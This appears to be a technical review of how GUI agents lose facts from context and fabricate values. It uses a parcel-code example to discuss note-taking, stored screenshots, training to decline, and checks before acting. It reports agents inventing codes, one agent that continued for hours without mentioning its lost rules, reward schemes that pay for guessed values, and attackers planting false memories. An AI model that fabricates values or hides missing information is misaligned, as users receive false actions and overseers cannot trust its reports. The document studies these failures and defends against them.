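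$$s = \alpha\, v + (1 - \alpha)\, t$$

Here $v$ measures how well the request matches the stored photo and $t$ how well it matches the description, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the photo counts. The agent then receives the photos and descriptions of the five products with the highest scores.

In a smaller comparison with Gemini, searching by both photo and description with $\alpha = 0.75$ gave 82.0% success. Searching by photo alone gave 79.7%, and by description alone 65.1%. The photos contributed more than the descriptions, which added 2.3 percentage points over photos alone.

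The written descriptions named both the object and its colour for only 16.5% of the products. This is a rare direct measurement of how often a description keeps a detail that nobody asked for. It supports the earlier point that a summary preserves an unexpected code only by chance. The exact percentage depends on the prompt, which told the describing model to focus on the product itself.

Yet the Caption design succeeded about half the time or more. Some descriptions may have named the object without its colour. The memory store also included the address of each remembered product's page, so the agent could reopen the page and look at the photo again. If that explains much of the gap, even the parcel agent's vague summary line could be nearly as useful as the code itself.

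Unlike a sliding window, which drops older screens, DualMem did not seem to do worse just because it had seen a product longer ago. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 15 sessions, it found 75.4% of products from the previous session and 78.5% of those from 14 sessions earlier. Success fell as the total number of sessions grew, probably because its memory held more products to confuse with the right one.

DMV-Bench also doesn't show what an agent does when it can't find the fact. The prompt tells the agent not to guess the address of a product it has never seen, and the agent can end a failed search with the command "done". Tang and colleagues count this as a failure, the same as picking the wrong product. The 0% scores without memory might therefore come from agents that gave up without guessing, chose a product at random, or ran out of steps.

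### Accounts from everyday use

Developers have also described agents losing information during ordinary work. In one case, a coding agent's conversation grew long enough to trigger compaction, which removed the project's rules for naming and organising files. The agent worked for more than two hours without mentioning that the rules were gone, and the developer then had to review and correct 40 files. This case is only partly comparable to the missing parcel code, because the lost information was text and the agent broke rules instead of inventing a value. It does show that an agent can keep working for a long time after losing information it needs. However, the explanation is the developer's own, and one account isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

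## Trials of written notes and stored screenshots

In MemGUI-Bench, one agent finished many more tasks when it kept its full conversation, but keeping every old screenshot takes a lot of compute. Remedies that use less compute save only part of what the agent sees. The agent can write a fact down before the screenshot leaves the context, or its software can store the picture elsewhere so that the agent can reopen it. Trials of these remedies cover the loss of the screen and whether the agent finishes the task, but they rarely measure how often an agent without the fact invents one.

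### Training an agent to write facts down

Wang and colleagues designed *STAMP* to train an agent to take notes. Most training data for phone agents records only taps and typing, and the researchers argue that models therefore never learn which details to keep or when to record them. To teach this, they built simulated phone apps in which they control which fact appears, where it appears and when the task requires it.

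Each app is a web page that a language model writes from two short specifications. The first describes the app, such as a fictional social network called StarWave with tabs and distracting extras, and the second describes the task, such as reading the dates on three pages and submitting the name that goes with the latest date. The agent enters its answer on a separate page from the facts. Because the researchers' software decides where the facts go, it can identify which steps need a note and what the note should contain. Test runs averaged about 13 to 15 steps, long enough for the early pages to drop out of a window of five screenshots.

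At each step, the trained agent, Stamp-GUI, writes its reasoning, an action and a memory line, which can be "none". Its context keeps the latest five turns in full, including their screenshots, but only the action and memory line from older turns. At step 12 of the parcel example, the context could therefore still contain the action "opened the courier's message" and the memory line "collection code 481906" from step 3.

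Training starts with 4,194 recorded runs. Since few steps need a note, a model could do well on this data while leaving the memory line empty. The researchers counter this by giving those steps extra weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\left(w_t^a L_t^a + w_t^m L_t^m + L_t^c\right)$$

The terms $L_t^a$, $L_t^m$ and $L_t^c$ measure the errors in the action, memory line and reasoning at step $t$. The weight $w_t$ is $n$ if the step needs a note and 1 if it doesn't. The researchers can use the other two weights to exclude labels that a checking model rejects. If one step in 12 needs a note, that step has 8% of the total weight when $n$ is 1, and 31% when $n$ is 5.

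The agent then practises in 356 simulated apps, with this reward for each run:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,\Gamma$$

The task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The format term subtracts 0.3 for badly formatted output. $\Gamma$, another model's score for the notes, is 1 if they are complete, 0.5 if partial and 0 if insufficient. With complete notes, a successful run receives 1.3 and a failed run receives 0.3.

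This reward encourages the parcel agent to record the code at step 3. But like a reward for success alone, it gives the agent no reason to decline at step 12 if it has no note. The memory term also covers only the steps that need a note, so the reward doesn't directly penalize an invented note at any other step.

### Good notes and unfinished tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the agent on Memory-World, a benchmark they built from the same kind of simulated app. The table shows results from one attempt at each task.

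| Model | Memory score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.2 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Think | 60.6 | 36.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think, the starting model for Stamp-GUI | 55.9 | 44.9% |
| Stamp-GUI | 77.9 | 75.3% |

A judge compares the agent's notes with the required facts and gives 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The benchmark's memory score is the average of these scores, not the share of facts recorded.

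Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes averaged 95.2, so even if every incomplete set earned half credit, its notes must have been complete on at least 90.4% of the tasks. It completed only 59.1% of the tasks, so it failed at least 31% despite having complete notes. The model may have struggled with the unfamiliar apps, made a mistake when comparing values or entered the answer in the wrong format.

It may also have ignored its own notes. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, reports 55 cases in which the memory text given to the agent contained the correct, latest value. The agent acted on that value in only 30 of them.

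Wang and colleagues interpret Stamp-GUI's high average scores for both memory and success as evidence that the agent relies on its notes instead of shortcuts, but the averages can't establish that. A memory score of 77.9 is possible with complete notes on as few as 56% of the tasks, and the agent completed 75.3%. It could have finished some tasks without complete notes by using recent screenshots, going back or guessing. In the StarWave example, a random choice among the three names would be right a third of the time.

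The memory scores aren't fully comparable either. The researchers explicitly told the general models to write down information they might need. They found that most models specialised for screen control didn't reliably follow such instructions, so they left those models' usual prompts unchanged and kept their full dialogue history. They looked for the facts anywhere in that history and the models' output. A low score for GUI-Owl may therefore reflect the missing instruction rather than an inability to write the fact down.

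Like the retention rate in MemGUI-Bench, neither score separates fabrication from other failures. "No match" covers both a false note and a missing one.

### How far the training transfers

Stamp-GUI also had an advantage because it trained in apps like those in the benchmark. Its results on two other sets of tasks are less impressive. The counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages and combine three difficulty levels.

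| Benchmark | Starting model | Stamp-GUI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-World | 44.9% | 75.3% | 59.1% |
| AndroidWorld-M | 4 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 17 of 39 |
| Selected MemGUI-Bench tasks | 16 of 81 | 19 of 81 | 51 of 81 |

AndroidWorld-M has just 13 tasks per level. At the easiest level, the tasks are simpler and the instructions spell out the steps. At the hardest, the agent receives the original, shorter instructions. Stamp-GUI completed six tasks at the easiest level and two at the hardest, although Wang and colleagues say it strongly resists the added difficulty. The starting model completed one task at the hardest level, only one fewer than Stamp-GUI.

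The researchers also added the parts of the training one at a time:

| Training so far | Memory-World: tasks completed | Memory-World: memory score | MemGUI-Bench: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 55.9 | 19.7% |
| Simulated runs | 57.5% | 68.3 | 22.2% |
| + extra weight on memory steps | 69.4% | 74.8 | 23.4% |
| + model that filters out bad labels | 74.3% | 77.4 | 21.0% |
| + reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 77.9 | 23.4% |

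The extra weight raised success on Memory-World by 11.9 points, almost as much as the simulated runs did, while reinforcement learning added only one point there. The gain from the extra weight supports the idea that an agent needs to practise deciding when to write notes. On the MemGUI-Bench tasks, the whole training added 3.7 points, or three more successes in 81 runs. The method clearly teaches note-taking in simulated apps, but the evidence that this carries over to real ones is much weaker.

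### Recording what a value is for

A correct note can still leave an agent unsure what to do with it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, argue that a stored value needs a role and a status. Otherwise the agent must work out from its history whether it has already used the value, should use it now or should wait. Their system, ATMem, puts a structured record into the prompt at every step, and the agent returns an updated version with its next action. For the parcel task, the record might look like this:

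| Part of the record | Purpose | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Whether the agent is collecting facts or acting on them | Acting |
| Sources | Places still to check and places already checked | Courier's message: checked |
| Constraints | Conditions from the user's request | Only the parcel that the user named |
| Fields | The details that make up one item | Courier, collection code |
| Items | The values, each marked "remaining", "finished" or "skipped" | 481906: remaining |

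Once the form accepts the code, the agent marks the code "finished". If the courier sends a replacement, the agent can mark the old code "skipped" and add the new one. The record doesn't update automatically, so an agent that overlooks the replacement will leave the old code marked "remaining".

In one comparison, Liu and colleagues had the same agent delete three expenses from a long list of similar ones, using either ordinary notes or ATMem. With ordinary notes, it deleted some of them, lost track of which were left and kept searching until it reached the 100-step limit. With ATMem, it finished in 31 steps. This is a single task that the researchers chose as an example.

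They also trained models to use the record. The first stage taught a model to copy successful runs. In the second, the model attempted each task 16 times, with memory available in half of the attempts. The reward for attempt $i$ was

$$R_i = V_i - \alpha z_i \rho_i$$

$V_i$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. $z_i$ is 1 when memory is on and 0 when it is off, $\rho_i$ is the share of steps at which the agent wrote a record, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for writing. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a successful attempt that wrote a record at half its steps would score 0.95. Training then reinforced the behavior in attempts that scored above the average for all 16, so the model learned to use memory where it helped enough to outweigh the penalty.

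Attempts with memory turned on earned higher rewards throughout training. However, the attempts without it still had their earlier observations, actions and written reasoning in context, so the comparison measures the benefit of organising that information. The parcel agent's problem is different, because without a note it has no copy of the code.

The trained 8B model completed 76.6% of tasks on AndroidWorld, compared with 73.3% for the 230B UI-TARS-2. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which raised the starting model from 47.6% to 70.7%. That stage taught the model to operate phones as well as to keep records, so memory can't account for all of the gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought the score to 74.8%, and the method with memory on and off added the last 1.8 points, about two tasks. That method also reduced the share of tasks in which the agent used the record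 from 45.7% to 31.9%, so many of the earlier records were probably unnecessary.

Liu and colleagues built a harder benchmark, DataScope, in which an agent must act on every entry that fits the request and leave similar entries alone. It has 32 kinds of task at three difficulty levels. At the hardest, there are 3.22 misleading entries for every correct one. These results are also converted from percentages:

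| Agent | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATMem-UI, 8B | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| MAI-UI, 8B | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| GPT-5.2 with a separate model to locate buttons | 6 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 1 of 32 |

ATMem-UI beat the best comparable agent by one task at each level, too small a margin to show that it reliably finishes more tasks. It scored somewhat higher for partial work, with 15.7 against 10.7 at the easiest level. Clear records of role and status may help, but nearly all of these tasks still went unfinished. The errors also often didn't involve made-up information. MAI-UI got stuck repeating itself in 40.9% of its failures.

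The score for partial work could still be useful for studying fabrication, because it penalises a wrong value more than a missing one. It is an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts correct entries, $FP$ counts wrong or unwanted entries, and $FN$ counts missing ones. Suppose a form needs four values and the agent enters three correctly. Leaving the fourth blank gives a score of 6/7, or 0.86. Inventing it gives 6/8, or 0.75, because the invented value counts as a wrong entry and the required value still counts as missing. The score is the same for an invented value and a misread one, but an agent that leaves the field blank gets partial credit, which it wouldn't get from a score that counts only finished tasks.

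### Screenshots from past tasks

An agent that writes notes has to guess what will matter. Storing a screenshot avoids some of that guessing, but adding more pictures to the context has its own drawbacks. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, using GPT-5.4-mini on 316 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. They gave the agent screenshots from similar tasks done earlier by people or other agents. These screenshots can show where a button is, but they can't contain the code from the current user's message.

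A language model labelled the failures, often with more than one label each. The last four columns show how common each label was.

| Memory given to the agent | Tasks completed | Wrong plan or goal | Misread screen | Missed a hidden menu or shortcut | Missed the click target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
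| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots helped the agent understand the task and the screen, but also made it more likely to overlook hidden menus and miss its click target. Choi and colleagues think irrelevant parts of the screenshots distracted it. Their system, AGMem, compares the screens before and after an action and keeps only the area the action affected. It also limits the search to memories that fit the current subtask and keeps a separate set of examples for recovering from mistakes.

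Cropping accounted for most of AGMem's gain in completed tasks, adding 5.4 points over full screenshots, while the rest of the system added 1.4. Choi and colleagues still conclude that cropping alone is not enough. The complete system more than halved the rate of misread screens compared with cropping alone, but it completed few more tasks. Many failures had several causes, so removing one may not have been enough. On a set of 50 web tasks, every version they report completed only one (2%).

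The distraction effect probably matters for dropped screenshots too, since an agent that restores ten old screens to find one code adds nine irrelevant ones. But AGMem's cropping would not be a safe way to save the code, because it keeps the area that changed after an action, and a fact the agent only needs to read may lie outside that area.

### Reopening a stored screenshot

An agent can avoid much of the clutter in its context by storing old images elsewhere and loading one only when it needs it. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each image a short name, such as "input_image_3". After every tool call, the model receives a list of the available names, which it can use to send an original image to a later tool.

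The researchers tested versions of this system on questions about images, using two models. With tools but no memory, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.2 overall and the 32B version scored 48.8. Adding memory that kept only text descriptions of the images the tools produced raised the scores to 44.9 and 49.1. Attaching the images themselves, so that they could be reused by name, raised the scores to 47.1 and 52.5. By these scores, the last step added 2.2 and 3.4 points, though the paper's text gives the gains as 3.1 and 4.5.

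Keeping the images helped more than describing them, whichever set of figures is used. This agrees with DMV-Bench, where written descriptions usually left out details nobody had asked for. However, the last step both showed the model more images and let it reuse them, so we can't tell how much reopening an image helped on its own. The tests also used single questions rather than long phone tasks.

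*PAL-UI* (2025) applies the idea to GUI agents. The agent keeps short summaries of its steps and has a "Retrieve" action that brings back an earlier screenshot. For example, it might reopen a login screen from step 2 to find the exact wording of an error. *Towards Long-horizon Agentic Multimodal Search* (2026) uses a similar design for web research, saving each image as a file with its own text identifier.

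The vague summary line would point the parcel agent to a stored screenshot, which would still show the code even if the message had since disappeared from the phone. But PAL-UI's agent is designed to retrieve a screenshot when it is uncertain or needs more detail, so a model that confidently makes up the six digits may never retrieve one.

Notes leave out facts that the agent did not expect to need, and stored screenshots are useless if the agent doesn't realise it should check them. Keeping both gives some protection against each failure, provided the notes are correct.

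### Mistakes that notes carry forward

A wrong note can do more damage than a missing one because the agent treats it as evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers put errors into the memory of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B during long conversations that included images. Changing a stored value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the altered values were still in memory.

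Wrong values raised failures by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another record or a stored image did. This is a good reason to keep the screenshot as well as the note. If the parcel agent wrote 489106 at step 3, the screenshot of the message would give it a chance to find the mistake.

Yu, Xu and colleagues found a related problem in systems where several vision-language models work in turn (*Visual Multi-Agent System*, 2025). When an early model describes an image wrongly, later models accept the description as reliable and build on it. In one model, the average share of attention on the image fell from 0.165 at the first turn to 0.063 at the twentieth, while attention on the instructions, including earlier models' text, increased. Passing on a small part of the image data along with the text reduced the problem, but it improved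 average benchmark results by only about 3% for the two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6.

These were separate models passing messages, not one agent reading its own notes. The risk is probably similar when an agent repeatedly summarises its history, because each new summary draws on the last. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that the agent writes into new memory. In the second case, deleting the original note no longer removes the error.

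*StateWise* (2026) compares 150 cases in which one memory record was correct, wrong or missing. A single wrong record made agents fail tasks and take unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed to finish. Removing 489106 from the parcel agent's notes would likewise leave it with an empty field and no code to enter, as it was originally.

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) shows that attackers can exploit the same trust by planting false memories in agents that store images and text.

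### Outdated notes

A note can also go out of date before the agent uses it. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studied this in a game on an eight-by-eight grid of ice and deadly holes. The agent had a note on each of the 64 squares, marking it safe or unsafe. In one version, the researchers then changed small clusters of squares, which made about nine notes wrong on average. The agent could always see the whole current grid, which was given as a text list in these runs.

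The table shows how often agents reached the goal and how often they died. In the remaining runs, they ran out of steps.

| Model | No notes: success / deaths | Unchecked notes: success / deaths | Notes checked first: success / deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8 / 28.0% | 14.4 / 74.4% | 32.8 / 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 / 30.0% | 40.4 / 49.6% | 49.6 / 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0 / 8.0% | 80.0 / 12.0% | 82.0 / 10.0% |
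| GLM-5.1 | 83.2 / 1.6% | 74.8 / 21.6% | 83.2 / 10.0% |

All four models died more often with unchecked notes than with none, though the difference was small for Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-4o succeeded half as often with unchecked notes and died more than twice as often. Without notes, it ran out of steps in 43% of runs, which is a harmless failure, whereas the notes made it act with misplaced confidence.

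The game was an unusually unfavorable test of memory because the agent could already see everything the notes could correctly tell it. A parcel agent may have no other copy of the code, and would then almost certainly fail without the note. The result shows the danger of trusting a note over the current screen, but it isn't a reason to stop taking notes. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes the same mistake in everyday requests, where an agent books the user's "usual" airline from memory although the current context already contains the new choice.

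Checking the notes before using them reduced deaths, especially when GPT-4o checked them in small groups. The death rate fell from 74.4% to 66.0% when it checked all 64 notes in one request, and to 31.6% when it checked them in groups of ten. Using the game's records to remove exactly the right notes brought no clear further improvement. Most of the remaining problems seemed to come from how the agent chose its moves.

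Checks against a picture were much less reliable. Sun and Zhang showed the same grid as an image and scored each model on finding the outdated notes, where 1 is perfect. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887 and GLM-5.1 only 0.067. GLM-5.1 rejected 4.5% of the "safe" notes about squares that had become deadly and 5.0% of those about squares that were still safe, so its answers barely depended on the picture. Across 6,400 judgments, GLM-5.1 never refused or used words such as "uncertain", and it often described squares that did not match the image. A phone agent that checks its notes against screenshots could make the same kind of error.

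Attaching the source to a note makes the note easier to check. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) tests this with lessons that agents save from past tasks. Its system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the records it came from, so the agent can recover missing details and reconsider the advice. Agents did better with the links than with the same lessons alone, and the lessons harmed their performance less often.

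For the parcel agent, a similar note might read "collection code 481906, courier's message, step 3" and include the name of the stored screenshot. The agent could open that screenshot to check for a miscopied digit, but if the courier had sent a new code at step 6, the screenshot would still show the old one. To find the new code, the agent has to open the messages on the phone again.

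## Trials of teaching models to decline and of checks before acting

Notes and stored screenshots make it less likely that an agent lacks a fact, but some facts will still be missing. The agent or its software must then detect the gap before the agent enters anything false into a form. Researchers have tried training models to decline and adding external checks on answers and actions. Most of these trials cover only the middle step, in which a model answers without the evidence.

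### Training on blank and wrong images

TIDE, the training method that Ahmed and colleagues designed from their two propositions, begins by teaching the model to match questions with images. The model receives a question and five candidate images, of which one is correct. Training adjusts the projector, the component that converts image data into a form the language part can use. Each image gets a score $s_k$ for its similarity to the question, with $s_0$ for the correct one, and the loss is

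$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\ln\frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s_k/0.2}}$$

If all five images score the same, the loss is 1.61. If the correct image scores 0.6 and the other four score 0.2 each, the loss is 0.43.

The second stage teaches the model when to decline. Each of 3,000 questions appears with its real image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as a different scanned document) and an unrelated image. The model learns to answer correctly when it gets the real image, and to output "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank" when it gets the black one. For the other two images, it learns a similar sentence saying that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.

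The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 other questions, again with four images each. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using a caption of the image the model had received, so it could tell an invented answer from a description of the wrong image. Human labelers agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts, so the measured mirage rates are probably too high both before and after training.

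The trial covered 15 configurations of 10 open models, three of which were trained with more than one random seed. The mirage rate on black and wrong images fell in every configuration, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, one model's rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%.

The researchers also retrained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different parts of the second stage. The middle columns show how often it produced mirages.

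| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Unrelated image | Declined with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Real images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Real and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Real images, plus text questions with no answer | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

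The model trained only on real images answered almost every question, which is good evidence that a model needs examples where the information is missing. Learning to decline on black images didn't carry over to wrong images. A phone agent trained only on removed screenshots may therefore do very well when a screenshot is removed but improve little when another screen is in view.

The first stage seems to matter much less. After the second stage alone, this model had a mirage rate of 6.1% and declined 22.2% of questions that had their real image. After both stages, the mirage rate was 6.0% and the model declined 29.2% of those questions. The first stage also differs from the contrast in the researchers' proof, and when they trained on that contrast directly, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

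### A similar screen without the fact

At step 12, the parcel agent still has genuine screenshots from the right phone, so the column for wrong images of the same kind is the most relevant one. Averaged over four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the main test, TIDE cut mirages from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on unrelated ones, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. The average also hides a large difference between seeds:

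| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | Declined with the real image | Correct with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Seed 0 | 35.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 1 | 15.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Seed 2 | 15.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Seed 3 | 30.9% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

Seed 0 had the fewest false abstentions but hardly reduced mirages on the images that matter most here. Seeds 1 and 2 cut those mirages by more than half, but declined about a quarter of the questions they could have answered from the image. A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest overall mirage rate in the trial, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of questions with their real images.

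Better models may also struggle with this kind of image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part from each image and asked ten leading models whether the part was visible. All ten gave the correct answer, "not visible", less than 75% of the time, and the worst did so 44% of the time.

TIDE tested single questions. Its training teaches the model to decline whenever the image doesn't show the answer, which could cause a new problem in an agent. If the parcel agent has a correct note of the code, 481906, it should type the code even though the form on its screen doesn't show it. A model trained only on TIDE's examples might decline, because none of them contains a written note that supplies the answer. Training for agents would need examples with such notes, along with cases where the correct response is to reopen the message.

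### HalluClear's eight error types

Jin and colleagues trained GUI agents directly. They first sorted agents' mistakes into eight types, four of perception and four of reasoning. The parcel examples in this table are illustrations.

| Type | What goes wrong | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Screen state | The agent misjudges the state of the whole screen | It types before the form has loaded |
| Element existence | It reports something that isn't on the screen | It "reads" a code from an empty field |
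| Element attribute | It mistakes what an element is or how it works | It takes the tracking field for the code field |
| Element relation | It mistakes where things are | It taps just beside the field |
| Instruction | It ignores the instruction for this step | It opens the settings instead of the form |
| Context | It contradicts its history, its reasoning or the permitted actions | Its notes contain 481906, but it types another code |
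| Logic | Its reasoning doesn't follow | It decides to rate the courier in order to find the code |
| Fact | It invents information that it lacks | It types six invented digits |

The "fact" type best fits the case of a dropped screenshot. In one of the researchers' cases, an agent needed a web address it had copied earlier, but the address was missing from its text history, so it made one up from words on the current screen. If the history had contained the address and the agent had failed to use it, the error would have counted as "context". "Element existence" applies when the agent claims that the current screen shows the missing code. Jin and colleagues found few "fact" errors, so their overall hallucination rates are little evidence about invented codes.

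To find reliable judges, the researchers labelled a set of agent responses, allowing up to three error types for each. Candidate models then had to name one of the accepted types or recognise that a response had no serious error. Gemini 3 Flash did so 81.4% of the time, Seed-1.8 68.8% and Qwen3-VL-Plus 60.0%, and these three became the judges. When several candidates disagreed with a label, the researchers reviewed it and sometimes added the candidates' answer to the accepted types. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also somewhat inflates the judges' scores.

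### Training on 9,000 samples

The training used 3,000 samples for imitation and 6,000 for reinforcement learning. It taught the agent to describe the screen, relate it to the goal and history, choose an action, and check that the action matched its reasoning. The agent also ends each step with a short summary, which could preserve a code from the screen if the agent includes it.

The judges estimated these hallucination rates before and after training, on steps chosen because agents often get them wrong:

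| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% → 25.0% | 56.6% → 24.5% | 56.7% → 26.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% → 21.3% | 39.0% → 23.0% | 41.8% → 22.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% → 21.7% | 38.5% → 21.6% | 40.2% → 23.0% |

The rate fell substantially under all three judges, though GUI-Owl's drop was 33 points under one and 16 under another. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate the same samples without the structured reasoning already lowered its rate from 57.5% to 39.2%, so much of the gain comes from ordinary training on GUI tasks.

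The reward could even encourage invented codes. Each sample has a recorded correct action, and the reward for the agent's action is

$$R_{\text{action}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the type of action is wrong} \\ 1 + w & \text{if the type and the details are right} \\ 1 & \text{if only the type is right} \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is 0.5 for typed text and 1 for a tap. Suppose the recorded action is typing 481906, and the agent has only the current form and a text history without the code. Typing the right code would earn 1.5, typing an invented one earns 1, and going back to the message earns 0. Stopping with the action "incomplete" also earns 0. Samples like this may be rare in the training data, and some instructions spell out the text to type. Still, a developer who adapts the method for long tasks should remove such samples or give credit for going back.

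### Detectors that work beside the model

A detector leaves the model's weights alone and tries to block a bad answer. Ahmed and colleagues compared several on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same mixture of black, wrong and unrelated images:

| Method | What it needs | Mirages | Declined with the real image | Correct with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Internal probe | The model's activations | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
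| Image–question similarity | A separate image model | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Repeated sampling | Ten sampled answers | 27.7% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| TIDE, seed 2 | Retrained weights | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |

The probe and the similarity score matched TIDE on mirages, but the model gave fewer correct answers with them than with TIDE. Unlike training, a detector can discard answers but not change them.

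Probes need access to a model's activations, so outside developers can't use them on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers also retrained the method from *Mirage Probes* to tell valid images from invalid ones and ran it as a detector. It let through about twice as many mirages as the second stage of TIDE (13.1% against 6.4%, as scored by a judge that received only the text) and declined more valid questions.

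Similarity scores work with any model because a separate network calculates them. Miah and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and compare the question with small patches of the image at each of CLIP's layers. Their score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,c + 0.25\,l + 0.15\,g + 0.10\,m$$

Here $c$ is the similarity of the whole image to the question, $l$ is the average similarity of the best-matching patches in the later layers, $g$ is how much that average rises from the early layers to the later ones, and $m$ is the slope of the rise. A low score blocks the answer.

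This detector cut the reported mirage rate to 7.5%, from between 57.3% and 75.0% without it. Those rates are shares of all the test inputs, a quarter of which had the right image. As a share of the invalid inputs alone, the rate was 10% with the detector and 76.4% to 100% without it.

This method also does worse when the images are similar. The CLIP score, combined with a check for blank images, had an AUROC of 0.905 on unrelated images and 0.740 on wrong images of the same kind. Among chest X-rays it was 0.497, no better than guessing. A courier's form that contains the words "collection code" and an empty field may be especially hard, because the words match the question well and the score could be high even though the digits are missing.

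Repeated sampling flags answers that change from one attempt to the next. In Miah and colleagues' comparison, its AUROC was only 0.606. It may do better on invented codes, which rarely match across attempts, than on these test questions, many of which had only a few possible answers. But if the model copies the same wrong order number from the form every time, the samples will agree and the method will miss the error.

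### Judges that read the record

Another model, called a judge, can compare a proposed action with the record of the task. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested this on tool calls, in which an agent sends text values to a program. Judges often receive a shortened record, so the researchers kept only the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each result. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. On one benchmark with long results, the seven judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when shortening had removed the source of the value.

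Worse, the judges favored a wrong value that was in view. In a controlled test, the researchers placed the correct value in a list with seven wrong ones. With the correct entry in view, four judges scored AUROCs from 0.92 to almost 1. When shortening the record removed that entry but left a wrong one in view, the scores fell to between 0.40 and 0.49. The three judges retested with the complete record all scored at least 0.98.

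A judge that receives only the parcel agent's last five screenshots therefore has the same problem as the agent. It might reject 481906 and accept an order number from the form. Sending every screenshot avoids this, but 100 full-size screenshots use about 269,000 tokens at Anthropic's rate for its newer models. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) starts with the final screen and a summary, then reopens earlier screenshots as needed. But it does this after the run, when the code is already in the form.

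Several other GUI checks also come too late for this purpose. *EchoPath* (2026) compares the screens before and after each action, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) has an independent model inspect new screenshots before the system marks a task complete. Both can confirm that six digits appeared in the field without establishing where the digits came from. *OS-Themis* (2026) does tell its judge to answer "uncertain" when crucial evidence is missing, which would also be a sensible rule for a check before the action.

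### Checking the source of a six-digit code

Ma and colleagues list several systems that check text tool calls in advance, including ProvenanceGuard, which looks for evidence for each value, and PACT, which tracks where values came from. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) proposes blocking a call until every required item, such as a recipient, has a specific identifier. Its rule checks that the identifier has the right type, so a wrong recipient could pass.

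The closest tested system to this kind of automatic check is for coding agents. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extracts the assumptions behind a command, such as "this file exists", and checks them before the command runs. On 2,508 commands, 94% of its warnings were right, and it caught about 72% of the bad commands, a figure inferred from the published scores. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, and agents fixed about 95% of the bad commands they were warned about. However, a six-digit code would be harder to check than a file's existence, which software can look up, because a made-up code has the same format as a real one.

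There appears to be no published trial of a source check on a GUI agent that has lost a screenshot from its context, but such a check could work as follows. Before the agent types an exact value, ordinary software searches for it in the user's instruction, the agent's notes and the text of the screenshots still in context. If the software finds the value, the agent may type it. Otherwise, the agent returns to the source screen. If that screen no longer exists, the agent asks the user or stops.

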